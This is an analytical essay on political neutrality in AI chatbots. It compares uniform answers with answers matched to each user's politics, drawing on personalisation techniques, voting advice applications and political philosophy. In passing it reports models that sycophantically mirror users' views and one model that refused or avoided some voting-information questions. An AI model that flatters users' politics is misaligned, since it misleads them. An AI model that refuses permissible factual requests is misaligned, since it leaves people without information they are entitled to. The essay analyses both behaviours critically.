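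Models do make guesses like these. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers presented ChatGPT with personas that never stated a political orientation, and its answers still shifted towards the views the personas implied.

A model's guesses about a user's politics are often poor. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they liked over two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Two models then described each student's politics from the conversation history. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions at least somewhat accurate in 71 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 percent. The remaining cases include some in which the model declined to guess, which was sensible when the conversations had nothing to do with politics. The sample is small and the models are no longer current, but a better model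 would face the same problem with a user who only asks about statistics homework.

The definition covers every user, so the system needs a way to answer people whose politics it does not know. If it uses a left-leaning baseline, conservatives who keep their politics private will get liberal answers. Asking the user or presenting both sides would be better.

When a system doesn't know a user's view, it could guess from what people of the same party, age or region usually think. Kirk and colleagues warn that this amounts to profiling, which puts people into categories without their consent and oversimplifies who they are. The guesses would also often be wrong. Suppose that on each of ten issues, 80 percent of a party's supporters share its position. A guess based on party would be wrong for one supporter in five on any given issue. If views on different issues were independent, only 0.8¹⁰,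 or about 11 percent, of supporters would agree with the party on all ten. Real views are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but many users would still get answers that reflect opinions they don't hold.

Relying on declared views also has drawbacks. Kirk and colleagues point out that giving explicit feedback takes effort, and that the burden may be heaviest for minorities whom the default settings serve badly. They also expect explicit ratings to reinforce selection bias more than implicit signals do, while implicit signals carry more risk of profiling and invasion of privacy. The effort seems minor for political answers, since choosing a viewpoint in a settings menu takes a few seconds. Selection bias is harder to avoid because a person who chooses a conservative setting will see fewer liberal arguments, even if they chose it freely.

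In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if it can faithfully adopt any perspective someone selects from a given set when it answers. They distinguish this from Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the whole range of reasonable views. Overton pluralism is much like Fisher and colleagues' reasonable pluralism.

Reflective neutrality needs this ability and also requires that a equal the user's own j. This makes it narrower than steerability. A liberal preparing for a debate could set a steerable system to answer as a conservative would, but a system that strictly followed Fisher and colleagues' formula would keep giving her liberal answers. Letting users choose the perspective avoids most of the guesswork, but some will choose one that isn't their own.

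### When a sycophantic model would qualify

A reflective system's answers can look like sycophancy, although developers build reflective systems on purpose and sycophancy is a side effect of training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which covers flattery and overly agreeable replies, from perspective sycophancy, in which a model excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint. It acknowledges that what counts as excessive is a normative question. If a conservative gets a conservative answer about taxes, a supporter of uniform neutrality could call it sycophancy, and a supporter of reflective neutrality could call it a success.

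Since the definition does not depend on the developer's intentions, a sycophantic model could in principle satisfy it by accident. It would have to move its answers by the right amount, which one can express as

y = a + b·u

Here u is the user's position, y is the stance of the answer on the same scale, and a is the stance for a user in the centre. The number b is the mirroring slope: how far the answer moves for each step in the user's position. Reflective neutrality requires a = 0 and b = 1, so that y always equals u. Suppose a sycophantic model leans left, with a = −1, and moves half a step for each step the user takes, so b = 0.5:

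| User's position | Matching answer | Sycophantic model's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (liberal) | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 (moderate) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 (conservative) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The model matches the liberal perfectly and gives the conservative a centrist answer, even though it shifts towards both of them by the same amount. Someone who tested it only on liberals would conclude that it met the standard.

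The evidence from real users also points to partial matching. In the student study, each student rated short explanations of possible government policies from 1 to 4 for how closely they reflected the student's own political views. Giving the model a student's conversation history did not by itself change the ratings significantly. Explanations scored modestly higher, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points, when the model had correctly guessed the student's politics than when it had not.

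The match would also have to hold for every user. Timoneda found that one system mirrored all users on abortion, while another accommodated only conservatives. In Lazovich's experiment, answers were less positive about senators whose politics were further from the user's, and the drop was larger for senators to the user's right than for those to the user's left.

Even a model with the right slope might be responding to the latest message rather than to the user's political views. A conservative who plays devil's advocate and argues for a handgun ban is still a conservative, so M_j should give her a conservative reply. A sycophantic model might well agree with the ban.

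Finally, the system would have to confine its agreement to politics. M_j shares the user's political lean, but the standard doesn't require it to praise her writing or accept her arithmetic. A conservative can tell a conservative friend that she has a statistic wrong, and a reflective system should be able to do the same. A model that has learned to please its users is unlikely to make this distinction reliably.

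### How to build a reflective system

M_j does not have to be a separate model. Kirk and colleagues describe personalisation as a change in what the model conditions on. An ordinary language model predicts each word w_t from the words before it, with probability p(w_t | w_<t), and a personalised one uses p(w_t | w_<t, U_i), where U_i is the individual user. Fisher and colleagues' j stands for a bias rather than a person, so everyone with the same bias can share a model, which lowers the cost.

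A system prompt is the simplest method. The developer, or the user through custom instructions, adds a sentence such as "Answer political questions from a conservative viewpoint." Fisher and colleagues consider this easier than retraining but less robust. Saved memory works similarly, but the system often writes the stored text itself, so the text can include views it inferred about the user unless the developer filters them out.

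A developer could instead train a few models with different viewpoints, perhaps liberal, centrist and conservative, and let users pick. Kirk and colleagues compare this to buying a suit off the peg, which may fit people of average build well enough. Such models would not match the views of a user who supports both abortion rights and gun rights.

The bespoke option is an adapter for each user. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, or grids of numbers, and retraining a matrix W with d rows and d columns can change all d² of them. A low-rank adapter (LoRA), which Fisher and colleagues suggest for this purpose, leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

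W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and the developer chooses a small value for the rank r. Each thin matrix contains d × r numbers, so the adapter adds 2dr numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096 and there are 32 layers. With r = 8, the adapter for one square matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Adapting two such matrices in every layer adds 64 × 65,536, or about 4.2 million numbers.

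At two bytes per number, and with about six bytes per word for a written profile, the storage works out as follows:

| Method | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile of 200 words | 1.2 kilobytes | 1.2 gigabytes |
| Three shared viewpoint adapters | 25 megabytes | 25 megabytes |
| One adapter per user | 8.4 megabytes | 8.4 terabytes |
| One full copy of the model per user | 16 gigabytes | 16,000 terabytes |

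The three shared adapters contain about 12.6 million numbers however many people use them, plus a short record of who has which viewpoint. A million personal adapters contain about 4.2 trillion numbers, which take up 8.4 terabytes and fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Storage therefore isn't a serious obstacle to personal adapters for a model of this size, though larger models would need larger adapters. Fisher and colleagues name computing and memory as a challenge for reflective neutrality, and they are right about full copies of a model.

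Training and checking a separate adapter for each user would be harder. An adapter learns from examples of the answers a user wants, and few people ask enough political questions to supply them. The students averaged 90 queries in two weeks across all subjects. A developer training models for three shared viewpoints can pool examples from many people. A safety team can also test three models thoroughly before release, which it could not do with a million.

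Tam's work suggests a method that needs even fewer resources. In earlier experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening or weakening the partisan direction in the model's activations as it wrote made the text more or less partisan. In principle, a developer could store one number for each user and push the model that far along the direction. But pushing towards one side sometimes produced text that leaned towards the other. A single direction also has the same weakness as a single j.

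### Limits on matching

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on personalisation, in which a lower tier cannot override a higher one. The top tier is the law, which rules out some content for everybody, such as incitement to genocide. Within those limits, each developer sets its own policy. One might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only more centrist positions. Users decide whatever remains, including reading level, style and other preferences that pose little risk to others.

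A developer that sets these limits has to give up the words "for every user" in Fisher and colleagues' definition. If it allows positions from −2 to 2, a user at 3 gets an answer at 2 at best. The choice of limits can also bring back the bias that matching was meant to avoid. A developer that allowed −3 but stopped at 2 would serve the far left better than the far right, and it would have to justify those limits. Some limits are clearly worth having anyway. A racist user has no good claim to a racist model, and Kirk and colleagues point to the harm such a model could do to other people.

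Data protection law restricts the data a system may process about a user's politics. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, puts political opinions in a special category with health, religion and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process personal data that reveal a person's political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent for a specified purpose. A user could give that consent by turning on a conservative setting after reading a clear explanation, but not just by accepting a chatbot's general terms of service.

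The rule also covers inferred views. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can belong to the special category even if they reveal the sensitive fact only indirectly. The case came from Lithuania, where officials' published declarations of interests named their partners and so could reveal their sexual orientation. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that infers a user's political party from old conversations.

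People can also withdraw their consent, so the choice of method has legal consequences. A developer can easily delete one user's prompt or personal adapter, but it is much harder to remove what a shared conservative model learned from one user's conversations when it was trained on those of thousands.

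## When one system can meet both standards

No system can give a liberal and a conservative the same answer about gun control (uniform neutrality) and also match each one's politics (reflective neutrality), but the two standards do not conflict for every pair of users or every question. Fisher and colleagues contrast the standards but do not work out when they conflict. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, uses only school mathematics.

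### How far apart two users can be

Suppose that a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative) can describe both people's positions and the stances of answers. On some question, two users are at u₁ and u₂, and the answers they get average y₁ and y₂ over many attempts. Each standard needs a tolerance, since no real system could meet either one exactly. Under uniform neutrality, the two answers may differ by at most ε:

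|y₁ − y₂| ≤ ε

Under reflective neutrality, each answer must lie within δ of the user who gets it:

|y₁ − u₁| ≤ δ and |y₂ − u₂| ≤ δ

The bars here mean the size of a difference, ignoring its sign. One can travel from the first user's position to the second's by way of the two answers. The first leg is at most δ, the leg between the answers is at most ε, and the last leg is at most δ. The direct distance can't be longer than this detour, so

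|u₁ − u₂| ≤ 2δ + ε

If two users are further apart than that, no system can meet both standards for them.

Take users at 1 and 9, and let their answers differ by at most 1. Then 8 ≤ 2δ + 1, so δ must be at least 3.5. Answers at 4.5 and 5.5 just achieve this, but few people would call them reflective, because the liberal at 1 gets an answer half a point from the centre. A system that gave both users a 5 would miss each of them by 4, so letting the answers differ by a whole point brings each answer only half a point closer to its user. The same trade continues all the way along:

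| Allowed difference between answers (ε) | Smallest possible mismatch (δ) | Answers that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 and 5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 and 5.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 and 7 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 and 9 |

Adding users between 1 and 9 makes the problem no harder. With ε = 1, a system could answer everyone at 5 + (u − 5)/8, with a mirroring slope of one eighth, and stay within both tolerances. Whether the standards are compatible therefore depends on the distance between the two users who are furthest apart. A developer who accepts a value of 1 for both δ and ε can meet both standards for users up to 3 points apart. That might be enough for a dispute over a town's parking charges, but it is far too little for gun control in the United States.

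### Questions without a conflict

The best answer to "How do I register to vote?" depends on where someone lives, but two neighbours with opposite politics need the same form and deadline. Because they need the same answer, a system can satisfy both standards with δ and ε at zero. Fisher and colleagues' decision tree accordingly prescribes no neutrality technique for such questions. Of the models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 93 percent of 44 voting questions directly, but Gemini 1.5 Pro refused or avoided 23 percent, which neither standard requires.

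An answer can meet both standards and still be wrong. A system that gave everyone the same false registration deadline would meet both, because the error has no political lean. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

Settled questions cause no conflict either, as long as a reflectively neutral system gives every user the same facts. If it also matched users' factual beliefs, the inequality would apply to any two users who disagreed about the facts.

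### The same rule with different results

On contested questions, the main way out is to apply one rule to everyone and let its result depend on views that the user supplies as part of the question. This makes room even for recommending a candidate, which Fisher and colleagues count as a weak point of uniform neutrality. The standard restricts only the influence of metadata, and views that a user states in the question are not metadata. If v stands for those views, the requirement becomes

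M(x, v|K) ≈ M(x, v|L)

The system gives the same answer to any two people who state the same views, whatever else it knows about them. It can give different answers to people who state different views without violating the inequality, because ε limits the gap between answers to the same question, and people who state different views are asking different questions.

Voting advice applications worked like this long before chatbots existed. The first was a Dutch paper questionnaire in 1989. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), was used 26 million times before the 2025 federal election, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025). The Wahl-O-Mat shows each user the same 38 policy statements, which the parties have already answered. For each one, the user can agree, disagree, choose "neutral"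 or skip it.

The scoring rules, set out in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), fit on a page. For each statement, a party gets 2 points if it takes the same position as the user, 1 point if only one of them is neutral, and 0 if they are opposed. Users can mark a statement as important to double its points, and statements they skip don't count. The match is the party's points divided by the maximum possible. In bpb's example, a user skips two statements and doubles seven, so the maximum is 86, and a party with 54 points gets a match of 62.8 percent.

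An invented example with four statements, two parties and two voters shows what the rule does:

| Statement | Party P | Party Q | Anna | Anna's points (P, Q) | Ben | Ben's points (P, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speed limit on all motorways | Agree | Disagree | Agree | 2, 0 | Disagree | 0, 2 |
| A higher inheritance tax | Agree | Neutral | Agree | 2, 1 | Neutral | 1, 2 |
| New nuclear power stations | Disagree | Agree | Neutral | 1, 1 | Agree | 0, 2 |
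| Compulsory military service | Disagree | Agree | Agree | 0, 2 | Neutral | 1, 1 |
| **Total out of 8** | | | | **5, 4** | | **2, 7** |

Anna matches Party P at 62.5 percent and Party Q at 50 percent. Ben matches P at 25 percent and Q at 87.5 percent. The same rule gives them opposite recommendations, and if they exchanged answers they would exchange results. The calculation does not use their age, address or past votes. Researchers who study these applications treat this as a basic requirement. In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) call it "fairness", meaning that an application uses people's positions on issues and no other characteristics of voters or candidates. They note that the Swiss application Smartvote falls slightly short because it breaks ties by last name.

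The result is also reflective, though in a narrower sense than Fisher and colleagues use. Under their definition, Anna would get a model that shares her politics. The Wahl-O-Mat shows her which party's positions are closest to hers, without arguing for that party. It reflects her views back to her, much as Rogers's therapist did with "You feel".

Applying the same rule to everyone isn't enough, because a system that guesses each user's politics from old conversations and then agrees with them also follows a single rule. The Wahl-O-Mat differs because users deliberately supply their views for this purpose and nothing else affects the result. The guessing system doesn't satisfy the formula above, because two people who ask the same question and state the same views can get different answers if their saved conversations differ.

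The method also suits only requests for a comparison, such as which party or ballot measure fits what the user wants. Someone who asks a chatbot for its own opinion on gun control hasn't given any views to compare, so the system has to ask for some or fall back on an answer that would work for everybody.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

A chatbot can nominally follow the same procedure but do it badly. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Saproza, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash recommended parties to 6,022 German survey respondents, using only their policy preferences and priorities. Following the advice would have brought most respondents' votes closer to their views, and the benefit was larger for people with little formal education or little interest in politics. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that picks the party closest to the voter's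 views, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about. Gemini hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, which both have left-wing economic policies.

Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes a similar result in Japan. In an experiment during the general election of February 2026, five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voter profiles with left-leaning positions. The researchers attribute this to the sources the models could access. Marton's *KI med brøler* (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT received a fictional voter with exactly the positions of Hungary's Tisza party and named that party in one attempt out of ten.

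These systems worked from stated views, so metadata didn't cause their failures. A model can treat everyone who states the same views alike and still match them with the wrong party. The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to explain the statements and record the user's answers, and for a published formula to calculate the match. Any recommendation could then be checked by hand, as with Anna's.

### The choice of statements and weights

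A critic could reply that this only moves the political dispute from the system's answer into the questionnaire. The invented example supports this objection. If the designers had left out the speed limit, Anna would have matched Party Q at 4 points out of 6 and Party P at 3, so her recommendation would have changed even though her views had not. Marking military service as important also puts Q ahead, by 6 points to 5 out of 10. Anna controls that weighting herself, but she can't give weight to a statement the designers left out.

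Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, measured how much the selection of statements matters. They asked 1,000 Belgians to respond to 50 statements that political scientists from four universities had written for a Belgian application. Then they drew 500,000 random sets of 36 statements and calculated which party each set would recommend to each person. The Christian democrats' share of the recommendations ranged from 5 to 32 percent, and the liberals' from 0.3 to 23 percent.

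Those are the extremes of half a million draws. The Christian democrats' average was 16 percent with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so they received between 12 and 20 percent in about two thirds of the sets. The set the Belgian application used was close to the average for every party. More worryingly, the socialists averaged 39 percent of the recommendations, although they won 16 percent of the vote in 2007. Part of that gap is harmless, since people also vote for reasons other than policy. But if the original 50 statements favoured the socialists, selecting from them at random would not remove the advantage. When Walgrave and colleagues weighted the statements by how much attention each party's manifesto gave the issue, the results varied even more.

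Deliberate manipulation could distort recommendations more than chance does. Using data from Smartvote, Berdoz and colleagues calculated that someone who picked the questions to help one party could increase how often the application recommended that party by over 261 percent. Changing the matching formula could increase that frequency by up to 105 percent, and changing the numerical values of the weights by only about 15 percent. If these figures are typical, critics should examine the choice of questions far more closely than the weights.

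The formula can affect the results in ways that are hard to notice. At the time, Smartvote used Euclidean distance, which squares each difference before adding them up, so large disagreements count heavily. Suppose a voter answers "yes" (100) to two questions. One candidate answers "yes" (100) and "no" (0), and another answers "rather yes" (75) and "rather no" (25). Both candidates agree with the voter on one question and disagree on the other. Adding the differences gives 100 for both. Euclidean distance gives 100 for the first and about 79 for the second, so the candidate who hedged looks closer. Berdoz and colleagues found that some parties could quadruple their recommendations just by softening their answers.

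They suggested that Smartvote instead add the plain differences (city-block distance) or compare the angle between the two sets of answers. A Smartvote method note (2026) includes a worked example using city-block distance.

The critic is right that the dispute moves to the choice of statements, but that choice is easier to check. The designers make it once, before they know who will use the statements, and everyone can read the result. For the 2025 federal election, 36 people took part in the Wahl-O-Mat's editorial process, including academics, civic educators and young voters, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025). Parties can complain about a published list, and researchers can simulate the alternatives, as Walgrave and colleagues did. Designers could run the same simulation before publication and reject any set that gives a party an unusual share.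 These checks are harder to apply to a chatbot that chooses the relevant issues afresh in each conversation.

### Totals across a population

The two standards also differ in what determines a system's overall slant, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that 60 percent of a system's users are at 2 on the scale and 40 percent are at 8. A fully reflective system gives each group its own position, so its answers average

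0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4

The average of 4.4 is slightly liberal, although the developer never chose a liberal slant and no user sees an answer at 4.4. The overall slant of a reflective system depends on who uses it. If the users became 30 percent liberal and 70 percent conservative, perhaps because many liberals moved to a competitor, the average would rise to 6.2 without any change to the system.

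A uniform system has whatever slant its developer gave it, deliberately or through training, and that slant stays the same when the users change. No setting is obviously correct. A developer who wanted to minimise the average distance between answers and users would give everyone a 2, the majority's position. The average distance would be 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, but the minority would be 6 away and the majority 0. Giving everyone a 5 would put both groups 3 away, which raises the average to 3. The population's average position, 4.4, would still leave the minority 3.6 away and the majority only 2.4.

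A system that partly mirrors its users gets its slant from both sources. If it gives a centrist user an answer at 3 and has a mirroring slope of 0.5, its average answer in the original population is 3 + 0.5 × (4.4 − 5) = 2.7.

An average over all of a system's answers therefore can't show which standard it meets. In this population, a uniform system that gives everyone a 4.4 would have the same average as a fully reflective system, which gives no one a 4.4.

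## Which ideas of fairness support each standard

When two users are too far apart for one system to meet both standards, its developer has to decide which standard treats them more fairly. Fisher and colleagues draw on a decades-long debate in political philosophy about what it means for a government to be neutral. That debate grew out of religious tolerance. Arneson (1990), in *Neutrality and Utility*, describes the tolerant state as evenhanded between religious sects. Many liberals want the state to be evenhanded between all conceptions of the good, or views about what makes a life worth living.

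The debate applies only imperfectly to chatbots. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing a book for The New York Review of Books in 1983, held that politics must be neutral "among conceptions of the good life". That principle covers whether a religious life is better than a secular one, but not gun control, because a government has to have some policy on guns.

A company also differs from a government. Fisher and colleagues state that the principles apply to private actors such as AI developers, without arguing for it. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, thinks fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. A chatbot cannot tax or imprison anyone, but a company whose chatbot answers political questions for much of a country has far more influence than one person with opinions. The comparison with a government is therefore worth making,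 even if the company's duties are weaker.

### Aims, reasons and effects

Rawls (2005) distinguishes neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect in *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993. A state has neutral aims if it does nothing intended to promote one general outlook on life over another. It has neutral effects if its policies leave no outlook better or worse off relative to its rivals.

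Neutrality of aim is easy to satisfy because it rules out only deliberate favouritism. If a system leans left only because of its training data, its developer can have neutral aims and still give everyone a liberal answer about gun control. A developer who matches answers to users can also have neutral aims, as long as the purpose is to satisfy each user. A company would violate neutrality of aim if it adopted matching because most of its users already supported the party it wanted to win.

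Patten defines neutrality of justification by the reason for a policy. A state violates it when its fundamental reason involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. He describes legislators who give one church official status because they expect this to make citizens trust the state. They need no opinion on whether the religion is true, so their aim and their justification both count as neutral. Yet an established church is about the clearest case of a state taking sides, and Patten concludes that intentions are the wrong thing to examine. A developer who leaves a left-leaning baseline in place because retraining is expensive is in the same position as those legislators. Saving money is a neutral reason, but conservative users still get left-leaning answers.

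Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, reports an argument by Michael Pendlebury that people who lose out from a policy can reasonably find its neutral justification less convincing. For example, a conservative who hears that an AI system's left-wing lean would cost too much to fix might wonder whether the company would have paid to fix a right-wing one.

Judging neutrality by effects would count the slanted system as biased, but it would count almost everything else as biased too. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, defends liberal theory against the charge that it is biased towards individualistic ways of life, and argues that liberals such as Rawls never promised neutral effects. Patten follows him in pointing out that even basic liberties have unequal effects, since dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers when people are free to leave.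 Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, agrees that no feasible laws could be neutral in their effects on religion. Rawls himself gave up on neutral effects but kept neutral aims. This is less paradoxical than the view Dai and Xiao attribute to him, that the different kinds of neutrality are jointly impossible.

Neutrality of effect supports neither standard. A reflective system agrees with everyone, so it gives nobody a reason to switch sides, but leaving people where they are favors a popular view over an unpopular one that would have gained support in open argument. Similarly, Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a model trained to have no effect on how people vote would have to keep users from changing their minds even when they had good reasons to, perhaps by hiding information or lying. A uniform system will not have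 neutral effects either, because a fair summary of both sides may persuade more people in one direction than the other.

### Equal help for rival sides

Alan Montefiore defined neutrality in a conflict as doing one's best "to help or to hinder the various parties concerned in an equal degree". Raz took up this definition in *The Morality of Freedom* and borrowed Montefiore's story of the quarrelling children. The definition concerns what the neutral party contributes, which is easier to judge than the outcome, but anyone applying it has to decide who the parties are.

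Suppose 60 liberals and 40 conservatives ask a system about gun control. A reflective system gives each of them a good case for their own side, so it produces 60 cases for stricter laws and 40 against. Every user gets equal help, but the liberal side gets 50% more cases than the conservative side. A uniform system that presents both cases in every answer produces 100 of each. A uniform system with a liberal slant produces 100 cases for stricter laws and none against.

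Montefiore's definition favours the uniform system that presents both cases if the parties are the two sides of the dispute, but it also allows matching if they are the individual users. The first reading is more natural for a public dispute such as gun control, because the conflict is between the two sides and the law will bind everybody. The second makes more sense for a request that concerns only the user, such as help finding a political party that fits her views.

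Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, also depends on what the state contributes. It requires policies to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, however successful those conceptions turn out to be. In his example, a philanthropist could give two projects the same amount of money, or whatever amounts would make them equally successful. Neutrality of treatment resembles giving the same amount. A local authority that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket neutrally, even if too few people want to play cricket to ever make up a game.

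Patten contrasts the open field with an expensive lacrosse facility that the authority builds out of general taxes, while providing nothing comparable for other interests. Patten rejects the defence that the facility is open to everyone, including anybody who takes up lacrosse later, because people have an interest in pursuing the aims they actually have. A uniform system with a liberal slant is like the lacrosse facility. Conservatives can read its answers too, but the answers would serve them as well as they serve liberals only if they became liberals. A shared answer that presents both sides is more like the open field.

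Neutrality of treatment does not require everyone to get the same thing, however. Patten describes three ways for a state to achieve it:

- **Privatisation.** The state stays out of the matter and applies general rules to everyone. A chatbot could similarly decline to discuss contested questions.
- **Generic entanglement.** The state provides something useful to nearly everyone, such as a fire service that protects synagogues and all other buildings. Accurate voting information, the same for all users, would be the equivalent.
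- **Evenhandedness.** The state provides different things of comparable value, such as a skateboard park for some people and squash courts for others. A reflective system could qualify if its conservative and liberal answers were equally good.

Patten regards privatisation as the purest of the three but thinks a state will sometimes have good reason to choose one of the others, so his theory permits both standards. He also answers the complaint that neutrality is incoherent because it rests on values of its own, such as tolerance. He accepts that it rests on such values, but argues that a country can be neutral in a war even if its reason for staying neutral is partisan, such as keeping the friendship of a third country.

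### Equal treatment and treatment as an equal

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguished equal treatment, which means getting the same share of something as everyone else, from treatment as an equal, which means getting the same concern and respect. Equal treatment doesn't always show equal concern. If two children have the same disease, and it is killing one but only making the other uncomfortable, a parent who flips a coin for the last dose of medicine treats them equally but does not show them equal concern. In a democracy, though, showing citizens equal respect means giving each of them one vote. Dworkin considered treatment as an equal the more fundamental right.

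Uniform neutrality is the simplest form of equal treatment. A supporter of reflective neutrality can reply that liberals and conservatives need different answers, just as two sick children may need different amounts of medicine. Whether this is right depends on the question. Information about a ballot measure is more like a vote, since citizens use it to make a decision together and no one should get a better or worse account because of their politics. Advice about which party suits someone's priorities is more like medicine. For many questions about gun control, equal respect does not clearly favour either standard.

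For gun control, these ideas give different verdicts on three systems:

| Idea of neutrality or fairness | Same liberal answer for everyone | Same balanced answer for everyone | Answers matched to each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral aim | Yes, if the lean is accidental | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to serve users |
| Neutral justification | Yes, if the reason is cost | Yes | Yes, if the reason is user satisfaction |
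| Neutral effect | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Equal help for each side | No | Yes | Only if the sides have equal numbers of users |
| Neutrality of treatment | No | Yes | Yes, if the answers are equally good |
| Equal treatment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment as an equal | No | Depends on the question | Depends on the question |

Of the ideas of fairness that rule out any system, most rule out the one that gives every user the same slanted answer. Equal treatment is the only idea that rules out all matching of answers to users while allowing both uniform systems, including the slanted one. The philosophical theories therefore support a requirement of balance, which neither standard includes, more than they support uniformity or reflection in themselves.

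### The case for uniformity

A supporter of uniform neutrality can argue from the needs of a democracy:

1. Citizens who govern themselves together need shared information about the questions they decide.
2. Many of them get political information from AI systems.
3. If a system's answers depend on the user's politics, citizens can receive different accounts of the same question without knowing it.
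4. A slant is easier to find and correct when everyone gets the same answer, because anyone can check it.
5. Therefore, an AI system should answer a political question in the same way whatever the user's politics.

*The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) provides much of the support for the first premise. Rawls describes a deliberative democracy as one in which citizens exchange views, debate their reasons and accept that discussion may change their opinions. On fundamental questions, they owe each other arguments in terms that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He calls this kind of argument public reason. Freeman adds that citizens must share each other's reasons, not just understand them. He contrasts this with a view he traces to Hobbes, in which each person accepts the terms of cooperation for private reasons and politics is a bargain. A reflective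 system would suit the Hobbesian view well, since it gives each user reasons that already appeal to that user.

Rawls limits public reason to judges, officials and candidates for office, and writes that it does not apply to "media of any kind". Newspapers may argue from any outlook, and few people think a democracy needs them all to print the same thing. A supporter of uniformity therefore cannot simply apply public reason to chatbots.

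The comparison with newspapers still supports uniform neutrality in another way. A conservative newspaper is uniformly neutral with respect to its readers' politics, even though its content is partisan, because it sells them all the same edition. A liberal can therefore buy a copy and find out what conservatives are reading. If a chatbot silently adjusts its answers to each user, a liberal who asks it about gun control will not see what it tells conservatives.

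The third and fourth premises are therefore strong arguments against hidden matching, but they do not rule out matching that users choose and can inspect. If a developer offered a liberal and a conservative setting and let anyone switch between them, nobody would unknowingly receive a special account, and critics could check both versions. Only the first premise supports sameness for its own sake. It applies most strongly to facts, such as what a proposed law would change, and much less to a recommendation about whether to support the law. The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than uniform neutrality, that a system should give everyone the same facts and should not secretly adjust its political answers.

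Opponents object that uniformity would entrench the developer's baseline lean by extending it to every user. A rule that applies equally to everyone can burden some people more than others, as Freeman's example of dress codes shows. A ban on all headgear at work does not burden most people, but it forces some members of minority religions to choose between their job and their faith.

Supporters of the uniform standard reply that this is an objection to the lean, which the developer can correct. Critics can measure a uniform system's single set of answers, and one correction helps every user. A reflective system still has the lean when it has not identified a user's politics, and the lean is harder to find because it varies from user to user.

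That answers the objection only if developers do correct the lean, and outsiders may have little power to make them. Developers also need some way to choose a better answer. They could adapt Rawls's veil of ignorance, an imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice for their society. As *Neutrality* (2015) explains, the veil prevents these people from knowing their own conceptions of a good life. For a chatbot, the veil would apply to the developer's own politics, so it differs from withholding a user's profile. A developer who followed Rawls would choose the shared answer as if she might turn out to be on either side of the dispute, so she would have no reason to give everyone a liberal answer on gun control. She might accept a balanced answer, or she might prefer matching, so the veil helps with slant but doesn't prove that uniformity is right.

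### The case for reflection

Supporters of reflective neutrality can start from respect for each person's judgement. Patten argues that people have an interest in living by the conception of the good they hold, even if it is not the best one available. Goods that have no place in a person's outlook usually do little to improve her life, and directing her life by her own values is part of being autonomous. He thinks this interest is especially strong for religious and moral commitments. A Catholic who asks whether she should support a law on assisted dying may want help working out what her faith implies, and an answer that lists Catholic teaching as one opinion among several would be of little use to her.

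This is a good argument for following a request, but a much weaker one for matching answers to the presumed politics of people who have not asked. Respecting someone's judgement means treating her as able to weigh reasons, and she can't weigh reasons she never sees. Rawls makes a similar assumption when he says that the opinions of citizens who deliberate are not simply "a fixed outcome" of their existing interests. If a system predicts that a user is conservative and therefore leaves out the case for stricter gun laws, it prevents her from judging that case herself.

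Rawls does allow arguments that start from someone else's outlook. In what he calls reasoning from conjecture, one citizen argues from another's beliefs to show that they are compatible with fair political principles. He requires the speaker to be sincere and to say openly that she doesn't hold those beliefs herself. A chatbot could do the same by telling the Catholic user that it is reasoning from Catholic teaching. That would preserve most of the benefit of matching without the chatbot claiming to share the user's outlook.

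The next argument is that nobody should impose a single outlook on everyone. Fisher and colleagues note that a few large companies hold much of the power in the AI industry. If each gives all its users the same answers, these companies decide how millions of people first hear about a political question. Matching would limit that influence, at least over which conclusions users hear.

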